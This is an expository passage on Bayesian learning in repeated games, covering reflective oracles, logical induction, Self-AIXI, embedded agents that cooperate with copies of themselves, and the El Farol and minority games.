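3. A player who expects her opponent to follow this average can calculate what each action is worth, assuming that she plays as well as possible afterwards. Discounting makes distant rounds nearly worthless, so a finite calculation gives the value to any precision she wants.
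4. A calculation of limited precision can't establish that two actions are exactly equal in value. But a single question to the oracle picks the better action if there is one, and either action if there isn't. The best response is therefore a strategy in the class.

The opponent can follow the same steps. Each player's best response is then one of the strategies to which the other's prior gives weight. Leike stresses that this works even when the opponents are equally powerful Bayesians.

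Step 2 is harder when the prior weights add up to less than 1, as weights based on program length often do, because Bayes' rule then requires dividing by a total that the program can't calculate. Wyeth and colleagues solve this with a program that has a copy of its own code, uses the oracle to look up its own completed forecasts for the earlier rounds, and divides by those instead. The result may not be an exact average, but it gives every history at least as much probability as the weighted sum does, which is enough for a grain of truth.

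A player could also break ties deterministically, for example by always showing heads. That would be just as good a response to her beliefs, but in general no program can follow this rule, even with the oracle, because it can't tell an exact tie from a tiny difference. This is how players who only maximise expected payoff can end up in an equilibrium that requires randomising.

### The 2016 paper and its correction

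Leike and colleagues presented a solution to the grain of truth problem in 2016. They proved that a limit-computable reflective oracle exists, that the Bayesian average belongs to the class of environments it is meant to predict, and that the oracle is enough to compute best responses. They also showed that players who know one another's strategies can play a Nash equilibrium that remains optimal even after unexpected moves.

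The 2016 paper said that when Bayesian players have to learn about each other in a repeated game with known rules, convergence follows immediately from Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. Wyeth and colleagues, including two of the paper's three authors, later judged that it had neither stated nor proved this result fully correctly. The paper had not constructed the class of strategies that the theorem needs, and it claimed that every player must know that the others are Bayesian, which is unnecessary.

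The later paper constructs the class and completes the proof. Suppose every player knows her own payoffs, sees all past actions and plays a best response, computed with the oracle, to a prior that covers the whole class. Then, with probability one, play eventually comes as close as desired to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. In matching pennies between very impatient players, both end up showing heads about half the time, and neither can predict the other's next coin. The two players who each expected a biased coin also showed heads half the time, but their choices came in long runs that a better forecaster could have exploited.

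Wyeth and colleagues also extended the construction from two actions to any finite number, and to players who have different sets of actions.

### Thompson sampling in an unknown game

A grain of truth is not enough if the players don't know the rules of the game. Leike and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies between players who don't know that they are playing it, or even that they have an opponent. Even repeats heads, heads, tails, and Odd always shows heads, so Even wins two rounds in three. Even could win every round by always showing heads, and Odd could do so by showing the opposite of Even's pattern.

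Neither changes, because each has what the paper calls a dogmatic prior. Each is almost certain that any departure from the routine will bring a payoff of zero forever. Winning even a third of the time is better than that, so each player's routine is a best response to her beliefs. Both priors give some weight to the truth, and both players learn to predict what happens while they keep to their routines, but they never find out what would happen if they didn't. Kalai and Lehrer's players avoid this problem because they know their payoffs for every combination of actions.

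Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, makes players experiment. A player who uses it proceeds as follows:

1. She draws one hypothesis at random, giving each hypothesis its current probability under Bayes' rule. A hypothesis here covers the game and the other players together.
2. She plays a best response to that hypothesis as if it were certainly true. She continues until the remaining rounds account for only a small fraction of the discounted total. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a fraction of 1%, this takes 44 rounds.
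3. She updates the probabilities using what she has seen, and draws again. The fraction shrinks towards zero over time, so the periods grow longer.

Suppose Even assigns 1% probability to the hypothesis that always showing heads would win every round. A Bayesian with a dogmatic prior would never test it, but a Thompson sampler would act on it in about one period in a hundred, and success would quickly raise the hypothesis's probability.

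Leike and colleagues proved that in any computable game where all the players use Thompson sampling over the reflective class, the probability that each player's strategy is nearly a best response converges to 1. The players don't need to know the game or that anyone else is playing. If the oracle is limit-computable, so are their strategies. Wyeth and colleagues add the condition that the prior weights sum to 1 and are computable with the oracle, since otherwise the random draw might never produce a hypothesis.

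This result covers far more games than the one for Bayesian players, but its players don't always best-respond to their own beliefs, because a Thompson sampler sometimes acts on a hypothesis she considers very unlikely. The guarantee also compares her strategy only with the best she could do from her present position, so she can still satisfy it after an early experiment has permanently ruined her prospects.

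### How the class escapes the impossibility theorems

The reflective class meets two of Nachbar's three requirements, learnability and consistency. It also meets most of the third, diversity, since it contains every computable variation on its own strategies, such as exchanging heads and tails. It fails only the last part of diversity, which Wyeth and colleagues call purity and which requires every randomising strategy to have a deterministic counterpart in the class.

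One strategy in the class has no such counterpart. On day t, it asks the oracle whether program t on the list is more likely than not to show heads, then shows tails if the answer is yes and heads if it is no. Every deterministic strategy in the class is program t for some t, and on day t this contrary strategy is certain to show the other side. No deterministic strategy in the class can therefore imitate it every day. The contrary strategy is also on the list, and when it reaches its own program, it becomes the contrary program described earlier and shows each side with probability 1/2.

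This breaks the last step of Nachbar's argument, which extends his result from deterministic strategies to randomising ones. The reflective class may not contain the deterministic version that this step relies on, in which case Odd need not have an evil twin for it.

Foster and Young's theorem about small random changes to the payoffs holds whatever the players' priors, so it can apply even when purity fails. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable, so payoffs in it can't be arbitrary real numbers. They add that the oracle decides how to complete programs that never finish, so it can influence a player's forecasts enough to make two actions exactly equal in value.

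The reply shows that the two results are consistent, but it also means that the convergence theorem leaves out almost every game that Foster and Young consider, because a number drawn from a continuous distribution has zero probability of being computable with any oracle fixed in advance. Wyeth and colleagues show that any given probability distribution is computable with some reflective oracle. One could therefore choose an oracle to suit the payoffs after they are drawn, but that oracle would contain information about payoffs that Foster and Young's players keep private.

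### Opponents who are only partly predictable

The convergence theorems also require the opponent's strategy to belong to the class. Kusum studies what a predictor can learn about a sequence when only part of it follows a rule. In one example, every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits can come from any source, computable or not. Solomonoff's original mixture can fail to learn this pattern, but a version whose probabilities always sum to 1 learns it.

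With a reflective oracle, the proof that the predictor learns the pattern is short. One hypothesis follows the rule on the even bits and copies the predictor's own forecasts on the odd ones. The predictor's forecasts are computable with the oracle, so this hypothesis is in the class, and the predictor gives it a weight of at least 2⁻ᵇ for some number of bits b. The probability the predictor gives to the observed sequence is therefore always at least 2⁻ᵇ times the probability the hypothesis gives it. The two make identical forecasts on the odd bits, so the ratio of these probabilities changes only on the even bits. There the hypothesis gives the correct bit a probability of 1, so the ratio falls by at least a factor of 2 each time the predictor gives that bit a probability of 1/2 or less. This can happen at most b times, however long the sequence is and whatever produces the odd bits.

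Kusum extends this to rules that only set upper and lower limits on a probability, and derives a form of calibration that holds on every sequence. The results concern prediction alone, so they don't show that players who face such an opponent reach an equilibrium.

### The price of a shared oracle

All these results assume that everyone consults the same oracle, but many different oracles are reflective. Suppose each of the two drivers who want to keep to the same side of the road asks whether the other is more likely than not to keep left, and keeps left if the answer is yes. An oracle that answers yes to both questions is reflective, and so is one that answers no to both. A third reflective oracle answers each question yes or no with equal probability, which gives the equilibrium in which the drivers often end up on different sides. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that every Nash equilibrium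 of such a game corresponds to some reflective oracle.

The choice of oracle therefore determines which equilibrium the drivers expect, and the theory doesn't explain that choice. If one driver consulted an oracle that always answers yes to these questions and the other consulted one that always answers no, the first would keep left and the second would keep right. Each oracle is reflective, but only about programs that consult that same oracle. In a one-round game, sharing an oracle plays much the same role as Aumann and Brandenburger's assumption that players know each other's expectations.

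In a repeated game, the oracle determines less of the outcome, because it answers questions about what a given program would do but doesn't reveal which program the opponent is running. The players still have to learn that from experience, and their priors still affect the strategies they end up playing.

Wyeth and colleagues acknowledge that a shared oracle is hard to justify as a description of people. They speculate that it might describe members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind.

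Limit-computability doesn't make the theory much easier to apply. Leike and colleagues hope that it will lead to practical methods, and two players could agree to run the search to the same stage and use its tentative answers. But any fixed stage is an ordinary computation, so an opponent with somewhat more computing time can play a diagonal sequence against it. The players also couldn't tell how far their answers were from those of a true reflective oracle. The theorems are therefore more useful for proving that broad, mutually consistent beliefs are possible than for forming them.

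Assuming a common oracle is easier to accept when a single agent uses one oracle to predict its surroundings and itself. Wyeth and colleagues apply their construction to such an agent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles for groups of agents that each predict their own actions and those of the others.

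## Agents that predict their own behaviour

An agent that forecasts another forecaster also has to forecast itself. In the earlier example, two drivers want to keep to the same side of the road. One driver will choose the side she expects the other to choose, so he has to predict her forecast of him. If she forecasts well, this means predicting his own choice, which depends on the prediction he is still making.

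Self-prediction also helps an agent look further ahead. An opponent's move ten rounds from now may depend on the agent's own moves in the nine rounds before it. Predicting which moves it will probably make can take the agent much less work than finding its best action in every possible future. If each player has two actions, ten rounds have 4¹⁰ possible histories, or about a million.

Even with a complete copy of its own code, a program can in general determine what it will do only by running that code, and the forecast then comes too late to be useful.

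### Probabilities for unfinished calculations

Standard probability theory doesn't allow this kind of uncertainty. A statement must be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so a reasoner who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic must also be certain of every theorem, including the many theorems about what a particular program will output. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) offers a partial solution called logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues described at length in *Logical Induction* (2016).

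A logical inductor is a program that gives sentences in a formal language prices between 0 and 1, and revises the prices every day. The price of a sentence is both the inductor's probability that the sentence is true and the price of a share that will be worth 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. Meanwhile a second program, the deductive process, proves sentences and adds them to a list.

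Traders buy and sell shares at these prices. Each trader is an efficient program, meaning that the time it takes to choose its orders on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A trader exploits the inductor if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. A gain or loss is possible if it would result from some way of making sentences true or false that is consistent with what the deductive process has proved so far. The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the inductor.

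For any deductive process, some computable sequence of prices meets this criterion. The proof requires traders' orders to vary continuously with the prices. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that each day there are prices at which a given combination of traders can gain almost nothing. The inductor searches for these prices, adding more traders to the combination over time and limiting each trader's budget.

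### A sentence about its own price

For each day n, consider the sentence "The price of this sentence on day n is below 1/2." Suppose its price were 0.40 or less on infinitely many days. A trader could then exploit the inductor:

1. On one of those days, the trader buys a share for at most 0.40.
2. It waits until the deductive process proves what the price was that day. The sentence turns out to be true, so the share is worth 1 and the trader has gained at least 0.60.
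3. The next time the price is 0.40 or less, it buys another share, and so on.

The trader never has more than 0.40 at risk on its latest share, but its total gain has no limit. It can satisfy the continuity requirement by increasing its order smoothly from zero at a price of 0.41 to a full share at 0.40. If the price were 0.60 or more on infinitely many days, the sentence would be false on those days and a trader could profit by selling. The same argument works for 0.49 and 0.51, or any other pair of prices on either side of 1/2, so the price must tend to 1/2.

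The profit on each share doesn't disappear as the price approaches 1/2. At 0.499 the sentence is true and a buyer gains 0.501, while at 0.501 it is false and a seller gains 0.501. Continuity protects the inductor. A trader's orders must vary continuously with the price, so a trader that buys a share at 0.499 and sells one at 0.501 must place no order at some price in between, and the inductor can set its price close to that one.

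The contrary program that consulted a reflective oracle also led to a probability of 1/2, but the oracle's answer was random. Here the price is a definite number, and the sentence is true or false each day depending on whether the price is above or below 1/2, perhaps by only a billionth.

Matching pennies can produce the same situation. If Odd shows heads exactly when the inductor's price for "Odd shows heads today" is below 1/2, the price tends to 1/2 and so stays wrong by about 1/2 every day. The diagonal argument therefore still applies, but logical induction stops the inductor from being confidently wrong forever.

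An inductor can learn most other facts about its own beliefs. Suppose an efficient program picks one sentence a day, and the inductor prices each of them at 0.7. Its price for "Today's price of that sentence is between 0.6 and 0.8" then tends to 1, because otherwise a trader could profit by checking the prices. This self-knowledge is unreliable only when a price is very close to one of the stated limits, as in the self-referential sentence. The inductor also learns to trust its future prices. Its probability for a sentence, conditional on the sentence's later price being above 0.8, is eventually at least about 0.8.

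These guarantees hold only in the limit. *Logical Induction* proves that a logical inductor remains one if someone changes its prices on finitely many days. Its prices could therefore be nonsense for the first million days, and the criterion doesn't specify when they must improve.

### AIXI and Self-AIXI

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, both forecasts and acts, whereas a logical inductor only forecasts. In each round, AIXI takes an action, then receives an observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward. Like Solomonoff's mixture, it gives weight to every program that might be producing what it sees, and shorter programs get more weight. It takes the action with the highest expected total discounted reward, assuming that it will choose optimally from then on. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) calls AIXI a gold standard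 for practical programs, which can only approximate it.

Meulemans and colleagues describe AIXI as a decoupled agent. Its hypotheses are about how the world responds to its actions, not about the agent itself. AIXI chooses its actions without predicting them. No program can compute AIXI's behaviour exactly, so its hypotheses don't include a world that contains a second AIXI.

In 2023 Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, which also has a list of hypotheses about its own strategy and updates them by watching what it does. After a history h, it gives each action a the value

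Q(h, a) = E[r + δV],

and takes the action with the highest value. Here r is the next reward, δ is the discount factor, and V is the value of all later rewards if the agent goes on to behave as it forecasts.

Self-AIXI thus plans only one step ahead, but its planning was supposed to deepen as it learned. At first, it uses one step of planning to improve on the behaviour it expects from itself. Once it has learned to expect that improvement, choosing the best action given that expectation amounts to planning two steps ahead, and repeating this process would bring it closer to AIXI's unlimited planning. Wyeth and colleagues suggest that people plan in a similar way, because we make plans without knowing which strategy we will end up following.

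This process can get stuck. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between a reward of 1 now and moving to a position where, in the next round, one move gives a reward of 3 and the other gives 0. With δ = 0.9, the position is worth 2.7 to an agent that will make the right move. But if Self-AIXI assigns only a 20% probability to making the right move, it values the position at 0.9 × 0.2 × 3 = 0.54 and takes the reward of 1. It never reaches the position, so it never learns that it would have chosen well there.

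Planning two steps ahead would avoid this trap, but a longer delay before the reward would bring it back. Meulemans and colleagues prove that no fixed number of steps is always enough. For any number of steps, there is a computable environment and a version of Solomonoff's prior with which the agent never comes to respond optimally to its own beliefs, even though it has a grain of truth. This disproves a conjecture by Catt and colleagues that one condition of their convergence proof holds for all reasonable hypothesis classes.

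Catt and colleagues also didn't prove that Self-AIXI's own strategy was among its hypotheses. Wyeth and colleagues showed that reflective oracles make it possible to construct a list of hypotheses that includes the agent's own strategy, as did Meulemans and colleagues.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) deals with the unproven assumptions by making Self-AIXI explore. The agent picks a random action with probability τ and otherwise takes the one with the highest value. If τ is 0.1, the agent in the example tries the undervalued option 5% of the time and then usually sees itself make the right move. This version of Self-AIXI eventually does nearly as well as possible.

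### Universes that contain the agent

Self-AIXI learns about its strategy only from its actions and about the world only from what it observes. The embedded Bayesian agents that Meulemans and colleagues proposed in November 2025 don't separate the two. Each of their hypotheses is a whole universe, which gives probabilities for the agent's own actions as well as for everything it observes. Let w(λ) be the current weight of universe λ, and let ρ be the average of all the universes' forecasts, using these weights. In each round the agent updates twice:

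1. After taking action a, it multiplies w(λ) by λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h).
2. After observing e, it multiplies the new weight by λ(e | h, a) / ρ(e | h, a), using the updated ρ.

In the first step, the agent treats its own action as data and raises the weight of universes in which it was likely to act that way. Other agents may behave differently in those universes. When choosing, the agent evaluates each action using the weights it would have after taking that action. This requires it to give every finite history positive probability.

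If the prior treats the agent's strategy and the rest of the world as independent, the agent learns nothing about the world from the first update. An embedded agent that plans without limit then behaves exactly like a decoupled one.

### Two copies in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose two copies of a program play one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same payoffs as before (2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects). The program doesn't randomise, and each copy knows that the other is identical and has the same information, so each can infer that both will make the same choice. An embedded agent therefore expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates, whereas both players defect in the game's only Nash equilibrium.

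An agent may be unsure whether it faces a copy. Let p be the probability that the other cooperates if the agent cooperates, and q the probability that the other cooperates if the agent defects. Cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q, so the agent cooperates when

p − q > 1/2.

Meulemans and colleagues analyse a repeated version in which the agents care only about the current round. Each agent initially assigns probability α to the other being an exact copy of itself, and assumes that if the other is not a copy, its strategy was drawn independently from the same prior as the agent's own. A copy always makes the same move as the agent, and an independent player's move does not depend on the agent's, so p − q equals the probability the agent currently assigns to the other being a copy.

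Let mₖ be the prior probability that a strategy drawn at random defects for the first k rounds if its opponent does too. If the players are copies, k rounds of mutual defection require only one strategy of this kind. If they are independent, they require two. Bayes' rule then gives

P(copy) = α / (α + (1 − α)mₖ).

The table uses α = 0.2 and illustrative values of mₖ.

| Rounds of mutual defection so far | mₖ | Probability of a copy | Next move |
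|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | defect |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.31 | defect |
| 2 | 0.325 | 0.43 | defect |
| 3 | 0.2125 | 0.54 | cooperate |

Two copies defect for three rounds and then cooperate forever, because every further round of identical moves makes each more confident that the other is a copy. Unlike FairBot, they don't need to read each other's code. If the other player is not a copy and defects in the fourth round, the agent gets 0 instead of 1 in that round, rules out a copy and defects from then on.

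The prior determines whether they ever cooperate. If mₖ keeps falling towards 0.1 but never reaches it, two copies with an α of 1/11 or less will defect forever.

### Embedded equilibria

Mutual cooperation between copies isn't a Nash equilibrium, because Nash equilibrium tests a change in one player's strategy while holding the other's fixed. Meulemans and colleagues define a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's strategy is a best response when the agent treats its own actions as evidence, and each agent correctly forecasts the actual course of play.

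Kalai and Lehrer's theorem has a counterpart for embedded agents. Suppose embedded agents with a grain of truth play a repeated game in which they know their own payoffs and see every action. For any ε > 0, there is a time after which, with probability above 1 − ε, they are in a subjective embedded equilibrium except for forecast errors of at most ε.

The second condition doesn't cover moves that nobody makes. In the equilibrium where both copies cooperate, each is certain that it will cooperate, so it can't use Bayes' rule to predict the other's move given its own defection. Meulemans and colleagues define this missing belief as a limit, in which mutual defection has a small probability ε, mutual cooperation has the rest, and ε shrinks to zero. For every positive ε, an agent that defects can be sure that its copy does too, so cooperating is better. If the ε were instead assigned to the agent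 defecting alone, the limit would still be certain mutual cooperation, but the agent would expect 3 from defecting and would defect. The equilibrium therefore depends on a belief that is never tested, because neither agent defects.

For Kalai and Lehrer's players, mistaken beliefs about moves never made didn't affect the result, since some Nash equilibrium always produced the same course of play. Embedded agents don't have this guarantee. Meulemans and colleagues therefore also define an embedded equilibrium, in which the agents agree on how the others would behave if one of them acted differently. In a repeated game, agents that share a prior converge to the course of play of such an equilibrium, but agents with different priors may settle into one that no embedded equilibrium produces.

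Convergence is a much weaker result when the agents also have to learn the payoffs. In that case, any set of deterministic strategies forms a subjective embedded equilibrium for some set of beliefs, because each agent can have a dogmatic prior that keeps it from trying anything else. The players who never left their routines in the unknown game of matching pennies are an example. An embedded agent may also keep to its strategy for another reason, because it can treat its own departure from that strategy as evidence that it lives in a bad universe.

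### Similar programs and shorter descriptions

Copies cooperate only if they give enough prior weight to being copies. Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for simple hypotheses provides this weight, because a universe with two copies of one program has a shorter description than one with two different programs.

Suppose it takes 100 bits to describe each agent's program and 5 bits to say "the other agent is the same". Two copies then take 105 bits, while two unrelated programs take 200. Under a prior that gives an n-bit description a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, the universe with copies has 2⁹⁵ times the weight of a particular universe with two unrelated agents.

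The degree of functional similarity between an agent's strategy π and its environment ν, which includes the other agents, measures this saving:

S = log₂ [w(π, ν) / (w(π) · w(ν))].

Up to a constant, S is roughly the number of bits saved by describing the agent and its environment together, which is 95 in the example. Meulemans and colleagues prove that Solomonoff's prior always links agents to their environments, and that S has no upper limit across agent-environment pairs, whichever universal computer defines the description lengths. Similarity can also speed up learning, since it lowers the upper limit on an agent's total forecasting error by S.

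The theorem doesn't show that α is large enough for cooperation. A copy has far more weight than any one unrelated program, but there are vastly more unrelated programs. On a rough count, if "the same" takes 5 bits to encode, the universes with copies have about 1/32 of the total weight of those with independent agents. That makes α about 0.03, which is below the 1/11 needed in the earlier example. Simplicity ensures that the agents take the possibility of a copy seriously, but whether they cooperate depends on other assumptions.

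### Two ways to secure a grain of truth

The convergence results also require each agent's list of universes to include the one it is actually in, including the other agents making predictions there. To meet this requirement, Meulemans and colleagues extend the reflective-oracle construction from strategies to universes. Combining embedded agents with a suitable environment produces another program that can consult the oracle, so their universe is on the list.

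Their second method is a reflective universal inductor, a mixture of universes whose programs can query an oracle about the mixture's own predictions. A typical query is whether the mixture gives the next bit a probability above p of being 1 after history h. The mixture depends on the oracle's answers, and those answers must be correct about the mixture. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a consistent pair of mixture and oracle exists.

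A reflective oracle assigns outputs to programs that never finish, whereas the new inductor leaves their probability unassigned. This makes it closer to Solomonoff's original mixture, but it requires all the agents to share one prior and limits how many times each program can query the oracle per bit of output. That limit rules out unlimited planning, but the agents can still approach a subjective equilibrium if they plan further ahead as time passes and their approximation errors shrink to zero.

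### The objection from causal decision theory

Causal decision theory evaluates an action only by what it brings about. One copy's choice doesn't cause the other's, so a causal reasoner holds the other's choice fixed. Defecting then yields 1 more, as in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, even if the two choices are certain to match. David Lewis defended this conclusion in 1979. On this view, an agent's cooperation is evidence that its copy will cooperate, but doesn't cause it to.

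Embedded agents follow evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news. Meulemans and colleagues argue that causal reasoning is right for an agent outside the system it models, because its choice is an intervention on that system. But an embedded agent's deliberation is one of the events in its universe. To treat its choice as an intervention, it would have to ignore the evidence its choice provides about similar agents. Copies that reason this way each get a payoff of 1 instead of 2.

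The reply gives a good reason to use one's own actions when forecasting, but a causal theorist can accept that and still defect. She can agree that her cooperating is evidence that her copy cooperates, but deny that this evidence is a reason to cooperate. The higher payoff shows that two evidential reasoners do better than two causal reasoners, but not that either copy would have done worse by defecting while the other's choice stayed the same. The two sides disagree about whether that last comparison matters when the copies' choices can't differ.

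A decoupled agent can also learn to cooperate by giving weight α to the hypothesis that its environment copies its moves. Meulemans and colleagues show that this agent behaves much like the embedded agent in the repeated game, although it wrongly believes that its move causes the other agent's move. They consider a large α harder to justify for this hypothesis than for the hypothesis that an identical agent is present.

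Under functional decision theory, a third approach, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of every copy of its decision procedure at once. This also favours cooperation between copies. But the agent must reason about what would happen if a deterministic program gave an output that it doesn't in fact give, and nobody has a satisfactory mathematical account of that. Embedded agents avoid this problem because they are uncertain about which program they are.

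### From theorems to working systems

The case for embedded agents so far consists of proofs and worked examples. Meulemans and colleagues report no experiments, and no computer could run their ideal agents exactly.

MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, has a related design. It looks a limited number of steps ahead and trains a neural network to predict the moves that this search will choose. It uses the network's predictions in later searches, much as a self-predicting agent uses its forecasts of its own behaviour. MuZero's success shows that this kind of self-prediction can work in practice, but it doesn't show whether agents can recognise similar agents and cooperate with them.

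Language models that act as agents resemble embedded Bayesian agents in that a single network predicts both their own actions and what they observe. Meulemans and colleagues suggest that many agents built on the same model might use their similarity to coordinate with little communication. However, developers train these models on batches of separate examples, whereas an embedded Bayesian agent updates exact probabilities over one continuous history.

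Meulemans and colleagues expect that any practical version will probably lack a grain of truth, and they don't know how much of the benefit would remain. Their proofs also rely on a shared oracle, and they leave open how agents could manage without one.

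## Crowds of inductive agents in the El Farol bar and the minority game

No computer could run Solomonoff's mixture or a reflective oracle exactly, and people don't forecast that way. In *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, Arthur (1994) studied a crowd whose members each rely on a few simple forecasting rules and drop any that stop working.

He took his example from El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe that offered Irish music on Thursday nights. Each week, 100 people decide independently whether to go. The evening is pleasant if at most 60 of them come, and otherwise staying at home is better. They don't communicate, and they know only how many people came in earlier weeks.

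Suppose all 100 agents share the same forecast p of the attendance. If p is 60 or less, they all go, and if p is above 60, nobody does. The feedback map F therefore drops from 100 to 0, and F(p) never equals p, so no shared forecast can come true.

### A handful of predictors each

Arthur simulated the bar on a computer:

1. He wrote several dozen predictors, which are rules that turn past attendance into a forecast for next week. He dealt each agent a random handful of them, such as 6, 12 or 23.
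2. Each week, an agent acts on whichever of its predictors has been the most accurate so far. It goes if that predictor gives a number below 60 and stays at home if it gives a number above 60.
3. Everyone then learns the attendance, and each agent updates the records of all its predictors, including those it didn't use.

If attendance over the last five weeks was 76, 40, 56, 22 and 35, for example, the predictors disagree widely:

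| Predictor | Forecast | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Same as last week | 35 | go |
| Same as two weeks ago | 22 | go |
| Same as five weeks ago | 76 | stay |
| Last week's figure mirrored around 50 | 65 | stay |
| Always 67 | 67 | stay |

Attendance kept fluctuating, but its average always converged to 60. Because an agent went exactly when its predictor forecast fewer than 60 people, an average of 60% of the predictors in use forecast fewer than 60 and 40% forecast more. The agents in each group kept changing. Regular cycles also disappeared, because agents who noticed that the bar filled up every third week stayed home in those weeks.

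Arthur's explanation is that errors in either direction correct themselves. If 70% of the predictors in use forecast a crowded bar for a long time, only about 30 people would come. Predictors that forecast about 30 would then have the best records, and the agents who switched to them would start going.

### Is there a deductive solution?

Arthur claimed that the problem has no deductively rational solution, because nobody can work out the right forecasting model without knowing which models the others use.

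Game theory does provide solutions. Suppose a pleasant evening at the bar is worth 1, a crowded one −1 and staying at home 0. It is a Nash equilibrium for the same 60 people to go every week, because none of them would gain by staying at home and a 61st person would make the bar crowded for everyone, including herself. There are about 1.4 × 10²⁸ ways to choose the 60 people.

In another equilibrium, everyone goes with the same probability. Going must then be worth as much as staying home, so there must be an even chance that at most 59 of the other 99 people go. This requires each person to go with probability of about 0.601. Attendance then averages 60 with a standard deviation of about 4.9, and the bar is too full on nearly half the nights.

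Arthur noted that forecasting a crowded bar with probability 0.4 is a mixed equilibrium if the problem is treated as a game of prediction. He objected that this doesn't explain how people who reason in realistic ways would reach that equilibrium.

Böhm (2015), in *The El Farol Problem Revisited*, argues that nearly perfect forecasting rules exist in a large class of such problems, but that agents mistakenly look for them in past attendance. In his model the pleasure of going changes gradually with attendance, so at some critical attendance going is as good as staying at home. The rule is to forecast that number every week, whatever happened before. Everyone is then indifferent, so any number of people could go without anyone acting against their interests. If the right number go, the forecast is wrong by at most one person. Past attendance affects the next attendance only through people's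 forecasts, so people who extrapolate from it create the swings they are trying to predict.

This shows only that a shared forecast can be nearly right. A forecast that leaves all 100 people indifferent gives none of them a reason to go or to stay home, and Böhm accepts that choosing who goes remains a coordination problem. His rule also requires an attendance level at which people are indifferent. If the evening is clearly pleasant with 60 people and clearly unpleasant with 61, no definite forecast leaves everyone indifferent.

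Arthur's claim is therefore too strong as he stated it, since anyone can deduce the equilibria. But deduction doesn't tell a customer which equilibrium the others expect. The two drivers had the same difficulty in choosing a side of the road. Also, no shared forecast can be right if everyone responds to it in the same definite way. In *The El Farol Bar Problem*, a later account on Arthur's website, he compares this to the liar's paradox and says he wanted a simple example of indeterminacy, not a puzzle for others to solve.

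### Why the average is not enough

Attendance can also converge to 60 without any learning, as Challet, Marsili and Ottino point out in *Shedding light on El Farol*. Suppose each agent has a single predictor, picked at random from all the functions that turn past attendance into a number from 0 to 100. About 60% of the predictor's forecasts will be 60 or lower, so the agent will go about 60% of the time.

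Agents have more to learn if their predictors are biased, but Arthur reported that average attendance still converged when many predictors tended to forecast high numbers. He also expected more intelligent predictors to make no qualitative difference. But when David Fogel and colleagues let agents improve their predictors with an evolutionary algorithm, average attendance was 56.

The bar can also be badly used even when attendance averages 60. If attendance alternates between 20 and 100, there are 40 empty seats one week and 40 people too many the next. Challet and colleagues therefore consider the size of the swings around 60 more interesting than the average.

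### The minority game

Challet and Zhang reduced the bar problem to a simpler game to study these swings in *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game* (1997). An odd number N of agents each choose side 0 or side 1, and those on the less crowded side win a point. Everyone learns which side won, but not by how much.

Each agent remembers the last m winning sides, so there are 2ᵐ possible histories. A strategy is a table that assigns a side to each history. With m = 3, the table has 8 rows, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible strategies. At the start, each agent receives S strategies at random and keeps them for the whole game. After every round, an agent gives a virtual point to each of its strategies that gave the winning side, whether or not it used that strategy. It then plays the strategy with the most virtual points.

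Three agents with m = 1 and S = 2 can show how this works. "Copy" chooses the side that won last time, and "reverse" chooses the other one. Ann has "always 1" and "copy", Bob has "reverse" and "always 0", and Carol has "copy" and "reverse". An agent whose strategies are tied plays the one listed first. If all three agents choose the same side, the empty side wins. Suppose side 0 won just before the game began.

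| Round | Last winning side | Ann | Bob | Carol | Winning side | Who wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Carol |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | nobody |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Bob |

After round 1, Ann's "copy" and Bob's "always 0" each have a virtual point, because they named side 0. Both agents switch to these strategies and join Carol, so all three lose. In round 2, each agent's other strategy earns a point. Every agent's strategies are now tied, and the agents return to their original strategies for round 3.

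### Memory and the size of the crowd

Let A be the number of agents on side 1 minus the number on side 0, and let σ² be the average of A². A large σ² means the winning side often had room for many more winners. If each of the N agents chose a side by tossing a fair coin, σ² would equal N, so σ²/N = 1 is a natural benchmark.

Savit, Manuca and Riolo, in *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses*, simulated 101 agents with two strategies each, running the game 32 times for each memory length m. With short memories, the swings were much larger than coin tossing would produce. They were smallest at m = 6, well below the coin-tossing level, and slowly returned to that level as memories grew longer.

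The large swings arise in the same way as in round 2 of the three-agent game. The first time a given history occurs, such as 0, 1, 1, the 101 agents divide roughly evenly. If side 1 wins, every strategy that chooses 1 after this history gains a point. The next time the history occurs, agents tend to choose side 1 if either of their strategies does, and about three quarters of agents have such a strategy. About 76 agents therefore choose side 1 and lose. A is then about 50 and A² about 2,550, compared with an average A² of 101 for coin tossing. The strategies that chose 0 now gain a point, which cancels the earlier advantage, so the agents divide roughly evenly again the third time.

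With long memories this hardly happens, because each history occurs so rarely that results from other histories mostly determine which strategy is ahead. The size of the swings therefore depends on how many histories there are for each agent. Savit and colleagues found that results for many combinations of m and N fell on nearly the same curve when they plotted σ²/N against the ratio

α = 2ᵐ/N.

They put the minimum near α = 0.5. In *Statistical mechanics of systems with heterogeneous agents*, Challet, Marsili and Zecchina later calculated that a very large crowd with S = 2 has a phase transition, a sharp change in its collective behaviour, at α = 0.3374. A crowd of 101 can't get very close to this value, because α is 0.32 when m = 5 and 0.63 when m = 6.

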